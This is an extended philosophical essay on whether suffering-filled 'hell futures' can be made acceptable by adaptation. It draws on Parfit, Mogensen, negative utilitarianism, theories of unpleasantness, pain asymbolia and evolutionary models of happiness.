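One could try to limit how bad a hell future can be by saying that, beyond some number of victims, more victims hardly matter. Parfit tests this idea by imagining two ways history could end. In Hell One, the last ten people alive are innocent, and each spends fifty years in agony. In Hell Two, there are ten million such people, and their agony is just as intense but ends one day sooner.

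On the average view, Hell One is worse because each person in it suffers for one day longer. But Hell Two contains nearly 500 million years of agony, compared with 500 years in Hell One. Parfit thinks it is plausible that this increase outweighs the one-day reduction in each life. To deny this, we would have to hold that extra suffering matters less and less as the total grows, until another person in extreme agony would not be bad at all. Parfit finds that much less plausible than the Repugnant Conclusion. He concludes that each additional life of agony is just as bad, however many there already are.

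Parfit was also attracted to the idea that there *is* a limit to how much good happy lives can add. Once a period has, say, ten billion happy people in it, perhaps adding more doesn't make it any better. If goodness has a limit but badness doesn't, a population can become bad just by growing. He describes a population in which nearly everyone has a much better life than ours, but one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living.

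Suppose, for illustration, that the happy lives in any one century can be worth at most 1,000, that ten billion people are enough to reach that limit, and that one in every ten billion people is wretched, with a life that counts as −1. If 20 trillion people live in the same century, 2,000 of them are wretched, and the century is worth 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000. If they instead live ten billion at a time over 2,000 centuries, each century is worth 999 and the whole history is worth 1,998,000. Spreading the same lives over more centuries turns a very bad total into a very good one. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion and said he could not believe it.

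He had already tried to make the view less extreme by distinguishing compensated suffering, which occurs in a life that is worth living overall, from uncompensated suffering, which occurs in a life that isn't. He suggested that compensated suffering in an extra person's life doesn't make the outcome worse, though it would have been better if that person had suffered less. Without this distinction, he thought, a large enough population of people far happier than us would be worse than the present one, merely because each of them sometimes suffered intensely. The distinction avoids that result but not the Absurd Conclusion, which depends only on uncompensated suffering.

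Parfit's cases make it hard to defend a limit on how bad a hell future can be, or a limit only on the value of good lives. But it doesn't follow that enough good lives can always make up for the bad ones, and Mogensen argues that sometimes they can't.

### Suffering that nothing can make up for

Some philosophers have found it obvious that no good can make up for certain evils. Knutsson (2016) quotes the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who could not see how beauty, culture or other people's happiness could counterbalance a child being slowly tormented to death. In Brian Tomasik's version of the view, which Knutsson also describes, no good can counterbalance a person's suffering if it is so bad that at that moment she would not agree to go on suffering for any later reward.

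Mogensen reaches a similar view from premises that don't mention it. He does not claim that we should accept the conclusion, and he is mainly interested in what we have to give up to avoid it. Two of the premises are about lives:

- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- Whatever good lives we add to a world, we make the outcome worse if we also add enough bad lives, even if the bad lives are only just below zero.

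The premise about torture rules out the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. In Tim Mulgan's version, ten billion long lives of unrelieved agony are *better* than some vast population of lives that are not quite worth living. The total view implies this. Ten billion lives with a welfare of −1,000 each add up to −10 trillion, and so do 100 trillion lives at −0.1 each, so more than 100 trillion of the milder lives would be worse.

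Mogensen also needs three assumptions about ranking in general:

- Completeness: given any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Separability: if we add the same lives to both sides of a comparison, the ranking stays the same.

From these he argues as follows, where a "mild" life is one only just below zero:

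1. Suppose one tortured life were at least as good as some number of mild lives, say a million.
2. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would then be at least as good as two million mild ones, three as good as three million, and so on for any number.
3. But the premise about torture implies that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of mild ones. So the supposition is false and, by completeness, a single tortured life is worse than any number of mild ones.
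4. Now take any group of good lives. By the premise about outweighing, there is some number of mild lives that, added together with them, makes the world worse.
5. Replace all those mild lives with one tortured life. By step 3 and separability, the result is worse still.
6. So adding one tortured life makes the world worse, however many good lives come with it and however good they are.

If a life at −50 counts as tortured, B is worse than an empty future, and would still be worse with only one such life and a trillion lives at +20.

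Hedenius might have welcomed this conclusion, but others will find it hard to accept. At least some future people will almost certainly have terrible lives, so the conclusion seems to imply that an empty future is better than almost any future with people in it. Mogensen notes two ways to soften this implication. We could set the threshold at suffering so extreme that we aren't sure anyone will ever undergo it. And since the conclusion only ranks outcomes, we may still have strong reasons of other kinds to preserve humanity.

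Mogensen is also unconvinced that ordinary intuitions directly support the conclusion. People often cite Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in filth and misery. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who walk away. Mogensen thinks they are reacting to what the city *does* to the child. He would not react the same way if the child lived in a distant country and the city's happiness didn't depend on her suffering, but rescuing her would destroy that happiness. Jamie Mayerfeld, considering a similar case, says his own intuition survives this kind of change, so the thought experiment probably won't settle the matter.

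Anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to give up at least one of the five premises.

A few philosophers have given up transitivity, but Mogensen says he can't take that idea seriously. Giving up separability is less drastic, and average utilitarians already do it, but then the value of adding people can depend on the lives of ancient Egyptians or of animals on other planets.

Completeness is easier to give up, because some populations are plausibly neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. But giving it up helps very little, because it still follows that some fixed number of tortured lives makes a future worse than an empty one, whatever else it contains. Mogensen, following Mulgan's example, suggests ten billion as a reasonable number. He cites an estimate of 10^28 expected future people, so to keep the expected number of tortured lives below ten billion, each person's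 chance of having one would need to be less than one in a billion billion. A future with even one tortured life also still can't be better than an empty one, or equally good.

We could give up the premise about torture by accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Some philosophers don't find it repugnant, and Mogensen thinks his argument is a reason to be more lenient towards the total view, which implies it. We could also refuse to say whether the tortured population is worse than the enormous population of mildly bad lives. But then we would have to give up completeness as well, and we would still have to say that painlessly ending all sentient life would not be worse than a blissful future with enough tortured lives in it.

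That leaves the premise that enough bad lives can always outweigh good ones. To deny it, we have to hold that some lives are so good that adding them makes up for any number of lives just below zero. Mogensen describes a theory with this result, lexical total utilitarianism, which gives each life two numbers, one for deep goods, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for more trivial pleasures and pains. To compare two futures, we add up each number separately and look at the trivial total only if the deep totals are equal. A hundred people at (1, 0) and a trillion at (0, −1) add up to (100, −1 trillion), which is better than an empty future at (0, 0).

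The view that very good lives can outweigh any number of mildly bad ones may seem less strange when the bad lives belong to animals. American farms produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007. Mogensen thinks these chickens' lives may be only just not worth living, in which case the best human lives might outweigh any number of them. The theory also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because on this view no number of trivial pleasures can add up to one deep good.

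For a hell future, the choice between these options depends on how good or bad the lives in it are. If the workers' lives are only just below zero, then on the two-number theory a small elite with deeply good lives can make the whole future better than an empty one. The theory doesn't guarantee this if the workers are tortured, because a tortured life may be bad in the deep dimension too.

### The world-destruction objection

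The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism is that it implies we should destroy the world. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised it in 1958 by imagining a weapon that could instantly and painlessly kill every human being. Everyone alive would suffer at least a little if they went on living, so a negative utilitarian ought to use the weapon. Hedenius had raised the same objection against his own view in 1955, in Swedish.

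Mogensen points out that Smart's argument needs a weapon that would end all sentient life, because killing only humans would leave all the animals, whose suffering also counts. The objection has still been influential, and Mogensen says that few philosophers now take negative utilitarianism seriously. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* disputes that the view has no support, and notes that Arrhenius and Bykvist have called themselves "members of the negative utilitarian family". However, Arrhenius and Bykvist have also endorsed the objection to the strict form of negative utilitarianism.

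Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, argues that the objection to negative utilitarianism gives nobody a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, on which an act is right if it produces the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. Traditional utilitarians also have to approve of killing everyone if the killer could replace the victims with beings who would have a higher total. Knutsson does not try to show that negative utilitarians can escape the objection.

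Suppose the future will contain 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering if we live, but 300 of happiness and 100 of suffering if we are killed and replaced. Net happiness would rise from 90 to 200, so a traditional utilitarian should approve of the killing, but a negative utilitarian should oppose it because suffering would rise from 10 to 100. Knutsson adds that killing to prevent something worse, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. Killing people to make room for happier ones seems harder to justify.

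Traditional utilitarians might answer that nobody will ever be able to improve the world through such a replacement. Knutsson thinks negative utilitarians can give a similar answer, because an attempt to end all suffering might fail or make things worse. He adds that both groups have strong practical reasons to cooperate with people who disagree with them. He doesn't claim to know which theory is more likely to recommend killing everyone in practice, only that critics of negative utilitarianism haven't shown that it is the more likely one.

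His reply seems to work against traditional utilitarians, but not against people who reject both theories because they think killing everyone would be wrong whatever the totals. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, tries to avoid the implication by replacing negative utilitarianism's hedonistic theory of value with one based on needs, including the need not to suffer.

Another version of the objection involves no killing. Strict negative utilitarianism implies that an empty future is better than a paradise in which one person will some day have a mild headache. This ranking would be a problem even if nobody could ever act on it, so comparing what the two theories imply about killing doesn't answer this version of the objection.

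Knutsson answers by denying that positive welfare exists, so the empty future doesn't lack any. When he examines his own experiences, including the high points of his life, he finds relief and the absence of trouble but nothing he would call above neutral. If he is right about everyone, no life can be at +20 or even +0.1, and B and C are impossible. Total and negative utilitarians would then agree about every future, since there would be only suffering to add up. Most people will say they have had experiences better than neutral, and Knutsson admits that the dispute may come down to how we choose to describe them. But on his view, adaptation could raise the workers in A from −10 to 0 at best, not to +1, and their future would then be exactly as good as an empty one.

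## What it means for a mind to be adapted to a terrible environment

Adaptation can raise the workers in future A from −10 to +1 only if it makes their lives go better for them. That depends on what has changed in their minds, and people use "adaptation" for at least four different processes.

Suppose the workers spend sixteen hours a day in a machine hall that we would find unbearably hot and loud. They could come to fit it in any of these ways:

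- Selection: the population changes, though no single mind has to. The employer starts with a thousand workers of different temperaments, copies the ten who get the most done, and lets the others go. Births and deaths do the same thing more slowly over generations.
- Hedonic adaptation: a worker's feelings drift back towards their earlier level although the hall stays the same. She finds the noise unbearable in her first week, and a year later she feels about as well as she did before she came.
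- Preference change: she starts to want different things. She arrives hoping to become a musician, and after ten years without a free evening she no longer wants to.
- Design: somebody decides in advance what a mind will feel, want or be able to do. An engineer edits an emulated mind before starting it, so that heat doesn't distress it.

These processes can also combine. If the employer copies the workers who got used to the noise fastest, selection favours fast hedonic adaptation.

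### Not suffering, and working while suffering

Each process can produce a worker who doesn't suffer in the hall. It can also produce one who suffers there and carries on working.

| Process | A worker who doesn't suffer | A worker who suffers and carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The employer copies people whom the heat doesn't distress | The employer copies people who fear dismissal more than they hate the heat |
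| Hedonic adaptation | Her distress fades completely | Her distress fades a little and then stays where it is |
| Preference change | She comes to like the heat | She stops hoping for anything else, and the heat hurts as before |
| Design | The engineer removes the distress | The engineer leaves the distress and adds an overwhelming wish to finish the shift |

"Well adapted" can describe workers who don't suffer in the hall and workers who suffer but carry on. The hall is a hell only for those who suffer, even if it always looks like one to us. The adaptation argument depends on the workers not suffering, which we can't infer from the fact that they survive and get their work done.

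Selection makes the two especially hard to tell apart, because it acts on what workers do. Say a contented worker finishes 100 jobs a day and a frightened one finishes 101. An employer who copies whoever finishes most will end up with frightened workers, even without wanting them to be frightened. If the contented worker finishes more, the employer will end up with contented workers. We can't guess how the surviving workers feel without knowing whether distress helps or hinders their work.

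Distress often helps animals. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Pain Isn't Painful* points out that people born unable to feel pain tend to die young, because pain makes the rest of us protect ourselves. Pain is an adaptation to a dangerous world, so a creature can fit its environment partly because it suffers there. But pain protects us only when we can do something about the danger. In a hall where nobody can leave or turn down the heat, constant pain would be useless, and a designer would have some reason to remove it.

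### Is a mind suffering if it doesn't object?

A worker might say that the heat hurts and that she doesn't mind. To decide whether she is suffering, we need to know what makes an experience unpleasant, and philosophers give two main kinds of answer.

According to felt-quality theories, an experience is unpleasant because of how it feels. In *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, Bramble (2013) defends a simple version, on which an experience is unpleasant if it contains a distinctive unpleasant feeling. This fits what happens when you burn your tongue, since the burn seems bad in itself, before you have formed any attitude to it.

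Critics reply that nausea, an itch and grief feel nothing like one another, so they share no common feeling. Bramble answers that the unpleasant feeling runs through the whole experience in traces too faint to pick out one by one, so we shouldn't expect to find it as a separate sensation. The answer is coherent, but to accept it we have to believe in a common feeling that hardly anyone can identify.

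According to attitude theories, nausea, itching and grief are alike in that the people who have them dislike them. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, develops a theory of this kind for sensations. He starts from the rough idea that a sensation is pleasant if you want to be feeling it, where "wanting" means only being in favour of it, and then revises that idea twice.

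Someone who cleans a cut with rubbing alcohol may want to feel the sting, because it shows that the alcohol is working. The sting is still painful. So Heathwood counts only what people want for its own sake, apart from anything it leads to or indicates. Next, a man longs for the taste of a cereal he loved as a child, finally gets it, and finds it far too sweet. His longing was for a taste of that kind, and it doesn't make the taste he actually gets pleasant. So the attitude has to be about the particular sensation he is having, while he is having it. Put in terms of unpleasantness, the result is:

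A sensation is unpleasant at a given moment if and only if, at that moment, the one feeling it wants it not to be occurring, and wants this for its own sake.

Heathwood applies this to unpleasantness rather than pain, because a mild itch is unpleasant without being painful. He imagines a torturer who dresses her victims in itchy wool, feeds them rotten food and holds their heads under water, but takes care never to cause anything that strictly counts as pain. Nobody would excuse her for avoiding pain in this way. A hell future could likewise be free of pain in the narrow sense.

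Heathwood's theory gives some support to the complaint that we project our own reactions onto adapted minds. He loves vindaloo, but his mother finds spicy food painful. She would be wrong to infer from her own experience that his must be unpleasant. We could make the same mistake about the workers if we judged their experience only by imagining ourselves in the hall. A felt-quality theorist can agree, since the same spice may cause different feelings in two people. Neither theory lets us work out from the temperature alone how much the workers suffer.

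If an engineer removes a worker's dislike of the heat but leaves all her feelings as they were, Heathwood's theory implies that the heat immediately stops being unpleasant. Bramble's theory implies that she still has the unpleasant feeling, so she still suffers and has only lost her objection to it.

Heathwood asks whether we dislike some sensations because they are unpleasant, or whether they are unpleasant because we dislike them. He grants that the first view is more intuitive, but he accepts the second, which his theory requires, because he sees no better explanation of what such different sensations have in common. The question matters for the engineer's worker because if dislike is a response to something that is already bad, switching it off doesn't remove the bad thing. A sceptic could also doubt that the engineer can remove the dislike without changing how the heat feels. If that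 can't be done, the theories may never imply different things about a real mind.

### Suffering that nobody notices

Bramble's main argument against attitude theories matters for anyone who seems to have got used to something. It uses an example from the philosopher Daniel Haybron. You have lived for years with a refrigerator that whines, and you no longer notice it. Then the compressor stops, and you realise how obnoxious the noise was and that it had been spoiling your days. Bramble concludes that you were having an unpleasant experience without being aware of it. But you can hardly dislike an experience you aren't aware of, so unpleasantness can't consist in dislike.

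Heathwood (2017) replies in *Unconscious Pleasures and Attitudinal Theories of Pleasure* by distinguishing two ways of being unaware. You may be unable to say whether you hear the refrigerator, even when you listen for it. But if you would notice the noise stopping, it was part of your experience all along, and he thinks this is enough for you to have disliked it. If you wouldn't notice it stopping, he is tempted to say that you weren't experiencing it at all.

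Both philosophers therefore accept that you can suffer from something you have stopped noticing. If a worker says after a year that the noise of the machines no longer bothers her, her distress may have gone, or she may have stopped attending to it. We could switch the machines off for an hour and ask her how she feels. Sudden relief would suggest that the noise had still been distressing her.

Heathwood notes that the test can fail, for example if the person is distracted when the sensation stops. Noticing a change also doesn't show that the earlier state was bad. Heathwood discusses a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who lost his sense of smell, and only then realised how much pleasure he had been getting from smells he never thought about. Silence might also delight someone who felt neutral before.

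### Pain asymbolia

Some neurological patients seem to feel pain without objecting to it. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described this condition, pain asymbolia, in 1928. It follows brain damage and is very rare. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases. One patient said of a painful stimulus that "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me".

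The most systematic study of pain asymbolia is from 1988, when Marcelo Berthier and two colleagues pinched and pricked six patients, applied painful heat and pressed hard on their muscles. None of the patients complained, and some laughed. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) reviews the results.

Three of the patients also took a test with electric shocks of rising strength. On average they called the shock painful at 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. But the gap between where a shock began to hurt and where it became intolerable was more than 600% larger for the patients. Berthier's team treated the difference in where pain began as insignificant. On that reading, the patients seemed to recognise pain at roughly the usual point but not to be troubled by it. Griffith and Kind think one could read the difference as significant, and with three patients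 and five controls, it is hard to be sure.

The philosopher Nikola Grahek took such cases to show that there can be "pain without painfulness". Griffith and Kind think the evidence is much too weak to support this. In a report from 1948, two patients repeatedly denied that a pinprick hurt, even when it drew blood. One of Schilder and Stengel's patients did say that a prick hurt, but only after the examiner asked her whether it did, and she added that she didn't know what it was and that perhaps her heart was hurting. Many patients also had trouble understanding language. Griffith and Kind suggest that asymbolia is a symptom with several causes, much as one person may be mute because of brain damage and another because she has lost her larynx.

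In *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, Duval and Klein (2025) agree that the cases are rare and the reports ambiguous, but they still think asymbolics probably feel pain. Some patients have no language problems and do call their experiences pain, and we would expect some confusion from people whose pain no longer resembles the pain they remember. Doctors may have misdiagnosed asymbolia in the patients who never report any pain. Duval and Klein also point to more common experiences. People on morphine often say for a while that their pain is still there but no longer moves them, though Duval and Klein concede that these people are heavily drugged.

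The anatomy is uncertain too. Berthier's patients had damage to the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain, but *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* reports that no study had replicated the finding of asymbolia after insula damage. The patient it describes had lost much of the insula on both sides, along with other regions that researchers associate with emotion, and was still emotionally aware of pain.

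The case reports are fairly clear evidence that after some brain injuries, people can tell painful stimuli from harmless ones but don't react in the normal way. They are weaker evidence that these people feel pain and aren't bothered by it.

Even if that stronger claim is true, we can ask why the pain doesn't bother them. Bain (2014), in *Pains that Don't Hurt*, uses the analogy of a security system that detects an intruder. The alarm may fail to sound, in which case the pain isn't unpleasant, or it may sound without anyone responding, in which case the pain is as unpleasant as ours but the patient no longer acts on it. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that asymbolics have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. Bain agrees, but thinks this loss stops the alarm from sounding, since the patients generally don't wince or report anything unpleasant.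 He draws his conclusions only on the assumption that the condition exists.

Bain contrasts asymbolics with people who had lobotomies for chronic pain. These patients also said they no longer minded their pain, but they still winced at new pains. This suggests that the operation made them less anxious about the pain without making it less unpleasant. A worker who calmly says she doesn't mind the heat, but flinches whenever it rises, seems more like the lobotomy patients than the asymbolics. However, a flinch can be just a reflex, and a software mind might not have a body that could flinch.

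If asymbolics are free of suffering, that freedom puts them in danger. Some of Berthier's patients seriously injured themselves outside the laboratory, and another asymbolic was nearly run over because he did nothing when he heard a lorry's horn, though he recognised the sound. They would not last long in a dangerous machine hall. A designer who wanted workers like them would have to give them another motive to stay out of the machinery.

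Asymbolia also doesn't settle the dispute between Bramble and Heathwood. If the pain isn't unpleasant, a felt-quality theorist can say the unpleasant feeling is missing, and an attitude theorist can say the dislike is missing.

### Disliking a sensation and disapproving of a life

The attitude that matters in Heathwood's theory is directed at a sensation, for its own sake, while the person feels it. A nurse in a field hospital may be exhausted and nauseous for most of a year, want each bout of nausea to stop, and say afterwards that she wouldn't have missed that year for anything. On both kinds of theory she still suffered, because her approval of the year doesn't make the nausea pleasant, any more than wanting a clean wound makes the sting of alcohol pleasant.

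Conversely, someone may enjoy nearly every hour of his life and think he has wasted it. So we learn little about how a life feels from hearing that the person living it approves of it. A worker in the hall could sincerely say she approves of her life while wanting almost every sensation in it to stop.

If she says that she welcomes the ache in her arms, we should ask why. She may welcome it because it shows that she has worked hard, in which case the ache may still be unpleasant. If she can give no reason and just likes the ache, Heathwood's theory implies that it is pleasant for her, however odd that seems to us. An engineer who wants willing workers could make them devoted to the work, which would leave them miserable, or make them like the ache itself, which might not.

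### Three workers

Three minds work the same hours in the same hall and get the same amount done, so an employer might call them equally well adapted.

- The untroubled worker feels no distress.
- The resigned worker is distressed for most of the day. She has stopped hoping for a different life and never complains.
- The devoted worker is just as distressed, but she cares more about the work than about anything else and endorses her life.

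| Worker | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective-list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untroubled | Not bad, and good if she has any pleasure | Good if she mostly gets what she wants | Poor if she lacks friendship, knowledge and freedom |
| Resigned | Bad, unless her pleasures outweigh the distress | Probably bad, but it depends on which desires count | Bad |
| Devoted | Bad, unless her pleasures outweigh the distress | Possibly good | Mixed |

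The untroubled worker is the best case for the adaptation argument, but showing that her life is not bad doesn't show that it is good. If she feels nothing at all, a hedonist would rate her life at exactly zero, neither good nor bad for her. An objective-list theorist may think she lacks nearly everything worth having, but would rate her life below zero only if the list also includes bad things, such as servitude.

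On a desire theory, resignation can reduce the number of frustrated desires, but if Heathwood is right about unpleasantness, it can't remove them all while distress remains, because every unpleasant sensation comes with a desire for it to stop. The resigned worker can stop wanting to be a musician, but as long as she is distressed in the hall, she wants the distress to stop, and that desire is frustrated all day. If Bramble is right, she could in principle lose even that desire and still feel just as bad. A desire theorist would then find nothing frustrated in her life, which looks like a reason to doubt the desire theory.

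As Parfit suggested, a desire theorist could instead count only global preferences, which are preferences about one's life as a whole. If the resigned worker no longer has any, none can be satisfied or frustrated, so her life counts as neutral on this view despite her distress.

The theories differ most on the devoted worker. Suppose her day contains 20 units of distress and 5 of pleasure, so a hedonist scores it at −15. Suppose also that her desires for the distress to stop have a combined strength of 20, and her desire for the work to go well has a strength of 50. In the hall, the distress continues and the work goes well, so on a simple desire theory the day scores +30. The numbers are invented, but on that theory a strong enough devotion can outweigh any fixed amount of misery.

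Hedonists don't all have to agree on −15. Heathwood distinguishes pleasant sensations from being pleased *that* something is the case, and says he can be pleased that his baseball team won without feeling any pleasant sensations. A hedonist who counts this second kind of pleasure could give the devoted worker credit for being pleased that the work is going well. Heathwood thinks that one form of hedonism reduces to a version of the desire theory. A hedonist of that kind might come much closer to the desire theorist's verdict, though only if the worker knows that the work is succeeding.

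On an objective-list theory, the value of the devoted worker's achievement depends on the work itself. If she is helping to cure a disease, her achievement may count for a lot, even when weighed against her distress and lack of freedom. If she spends her life stamping forms that nobody reads, it counts for little, however much she cares about them.

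## Whether adaptation removes suffering

Evolutionary theory gives some idea of whether selection would produce workers who don't suffer in the machine hall. Studies of people who are paralysed, ill or poor show how far their feelings recover even if their circumstances don't improve.

### Why selection doesn't aim at happiness

Natural selection favours feelings that lead an animal to survive and reproduce, whether or not those feelings are pleasant on balance. In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng imagines a species in which each adult has ten offspring and three of them survive to breed. If a survivor's life has a welfare of +2 and a life cut short has −1, the ten lives add up to 6 − 7 = −1. If each adult had only five offspring and two survived, the five lives would add up to 4 − 3 = +1. But the first population triples every generation, while the second only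 doubles. Selection may therefore favour the larger broods, even though their total welfare is negative and becomes three times as negative with each generation.

Ng also asks why animals suffer at all. An animal that felt slightly good when starving and wonderful when eating would still have a reason to look for food. He answers that feelings use up an animal's resources, and each extra unit of feeling uses more than the last, so a mixture of reward and punishment uses less than reward alone. Suppose a feeling of strength x uses x² units of resources. To create a gap of 10 between eating and starving, the two feelings together use 100 units if they are +10 and 0, but only 50 if they are +5 and −5. Ng thinks the resources that feelings use also explain why we feel neutral most of the time.

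If he is right, a population that evolved in the hall for a million years might stop finding the heat painful, but other things would still hurt, because painful feelings would be part of the most efficient way to guide its behaviour.

### A measuring instrument that resets

The best-known economic model of hedonic adaptation is more encouraging. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2007) treat happiness as an instrument for comparing options. They assume that it has a maximum and a minimum, because a brain is finite, and that it can't register very small differences.

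Suppose a forager's happiness runs from 0 to 1 and she can't notice a difference smaller than 0.05. If her happiness rose evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for a thousand pieces, ten extra pieces would add 0.01 and she wouldn't notice them. If she usually finds about a hundred pieces, she would choose better if her happiness rose from 0 at 50 pieces to 1 at 150, because ten pieces would then add 0.1. If she moved somewhere she could find five hundred pieces, that range would have to move too. Rayo and Becker compare this to an eye whose pupil opens in the dark.

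They then work out the best scale. The forager's haul, y, is what she can expect from the action she chooses, plus luck. As the smallest difference she can notice shrinks towards zero, the best scale becomes a single step:

V(y) = 1 if y ≥ ŷ, and V(y) = 0 if y < ŷ

Here V is her happiness, and the reference point ŷ is the haul she could expect from her best available action. A step in happiness at ŷ makes it as easy as possible for her to notice when an action is slightly worse than the best one.

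The reference point moves as conditions change. If the amount of fruit drifts randomly from day to day, yesterday's haul is the best predictor of today's, so ŷ is yesterday's haul. The forager is happy if she gathers at least as much as she did yesterday. If the harvest falls permanently, she has one bad day and then the smaller harvest becomes her standard. If good and bad luck are equally common, her happiness is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, whether the valley is rich or poor.

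Other people's results can also shift the reference point. In one version of the model, happiness depends on the difference between the forager's haul and the average, because this comparison removes the effect of shared weather. A drought that shrinks every haul by the same amount then makes nobody less happy. So on this model, workers who all live in the same bad conditions might be as happy as workers who all live in good ones.

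The model doesn't tell us whether they would be happy in the sense that matters for the ranking. The numbers 0 and 1 are only labels for the lowest and highest readings, and Rayo and Becker point out that their results hold for any finite limits. Suppose we measure from the zero point, and each of three foragers spends half her time at each limit:

| Lowest feeling | Highest feeling | Average |
|---|---|---|
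| −10 | +2 | −4 |
| −6 | +6 | 0 |
| +1 | +10 | +5.5 |

All three make the same choices and adapt equally fast if their sensitivity is the same relative to the range. The model predicts that happiness returns to its average, but that average could be above or below zero.

An appendix to the 2005 draft of the paper adds a middle level of happiness that is best for the body, with a penalty for moving away from it. In the versions that Rayo and Becker work out, happiness varies symmetrically around that level. This still doesn't show where the zero point is, since the level that is easiest for a body to maintain might feel mildly pleasant or mildly unpleasant. *Why would evolution favor more bad*, an online essay, suggests that we judge outcomes against what we expect, in which case good and bad should have roughly cancelled out in the environment where we evolved. But this assumes that getting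 what you expect feels neutral. If someone expects to be in pain all day and is, the pain may still feel bad.

### Ng's argument and the mistake in it

Ng thought he could show that suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature. He called this the Buddhist Premise. In his model, n animals fail to reproduce for every one that succeeds. The successful animal gets an amount of enjoyment E, and each failure gets an amount of suffering S. Both depend on how much the organism spends on producing them, C_E for enjoyment and C_S for suffering. Selection makes the difference between success and failure as large as possible for a given budget:

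maximise E(C_E) + S(C_S), with C_E + nC_S fixed

The cost of suffering has an n in front of it because failure is n times as common as success. At the best division of the budget,

S′(C_S) = nE′(C_E)

where the prime means the extra feeling that one more unit of cost would produce. The more common failure is, the more expensive suffering becomes, so each failing animal suffers less than the successful one enjoys. Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness". He still concluded that the total suffering, nS, must be greater than E, as long as suffering and enjoyment cost the same to produce and each extra unit of cost buys less feeling than the one before. Mathematicians call a curve with this flattening shape concave.

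Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom*, found that the conclusion doesn't follow. At the best division, n = S′/E′. Substituting this into nS > E gives S × S′ > E × E′. That inequality holds if returns diminish fast enough to make the *square* of the curve concave, but it can fail if only the curve itself is concave.

The table shows three curves that all flatten, with eight failures for every success. The choice of eight is only for convenience.

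| Feeling produced by cost C | Enjoyment of the one success | Suffering of the eight failures | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C^(1/4) | 2S | 8S | Suffering, by 4 times |
| C^(1/2) | 8S | 8S | Equal |
| C^(3/4) | 512S | 8S | Enjoyment, by 64 times |

Groff and Ng's counterexample is the curve in the bottom row. They know of no direct evidence about which curve is right for real animals, so they conclude that this kind of evolutionary theory should leave us agnostic. They also try a logarithmic curve, because perception often seems to follow one. With this curve, the balance can still go either way, although it may lean more towards suffering in organisms with more intense experiences. If a similar curve applied to the minds in a hell future, making them more sentient could make the balance worse. But Groff and Ng present the logarithm as an illustration, and the evidence for it is indirect.

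Ng has another argument that doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. A bullfrog lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs in a brood. If the population is stable, on average only one of a mother's daughters survives to breed, and most of the other offspring starve or get eaten. Ng finds it hard to believe that such short lives are good. In a talk about the correction, Groff said that the correction doesn't directly challenge this argument, and that the evidence on whether an early death means a bad life is very uncertain.

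### Signals that can't fade

The corrected model seems to help the adaptation argument. If suffering becomes less intense as it becomes more common, and nearly everyone in the hall is in distress, then selection should eventually make that distress mild. Lukas Gloor calls this reasoning the "Evening Out Argument" and doubts that it applies to much of what animals feel. In *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026), he accepts that it may work for adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and gain little from learning to protect their legs. Baby sea turtles are different because, although most die young, the survivors may live for decades and need their limbs throughout. Only survivors reproduce, so selection would do little to make a bird's attack hurt a baby turtle less.

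Gloor's main objection concerns hunger, fear and other background states. The pain of an injury can teach an animal to avoid something and is then no longer needed, but hunger has to keep the animal looking for food as long as it needs food. An animal that got used to hunger would stop foraging and die, so hunger can't fade merely because the animal feels it often.

Adaptation could remove some kinds of suffering and leave others, which seems compatible with Rayo and Becker's model. A forager may stop being disappointed by a small harvest and still feel hungry after eating it. Similarly, brain emulations on subsistence wages could stop minding that they are poor but stay anxious about next month's rent if the anxiety helps them pay it.

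Suffering may also persist when it does too little harm to reproduction for selection to remove it. Many animals carry internal parasites that they can't do anything about, and many old animals have arthritis. The pain is useless, but selection hardly acts on it. Gloor points out that selection would act against chronic bliss, because an animal that was always blissful would probably stop doing what it needs to do to survive. So evolved minds can get stuck in misery more easily than in happiness.

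Selection also takes time, and the hell future might arrive much faster than a population could evolve to fit it. Gloor thinks sudden changes to an environment are more likely to make animals' lives worse than better. Copying would speed up selection, since an employer could choose among a thousand ems in an afternoon. But the employer would select for productivity, and as Gloor notes, there may be no single setting that controls how much a mind suffers. Making workers less afraid could lead them to take more risks and get hurt more often.

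### How far people recover

The evidence from people is more direct, but it covers much milder conditions than many hell futures would contain. How completely people recover varies a lot.

The most famous study is much weaker evidence for adaptation than its reputation suggests. In *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) interviewed people who had won large lottery prizes, people recently paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group. Everyone rated their happiness, and their enjoyment of everyday things such as talking to a friend, from 0 to 5.

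| Group | People | Present happiness | Everyday pleasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 22 | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| Comparison group | 22 | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Paralysed accident victims | 29 | 2.96 | 3.48 |

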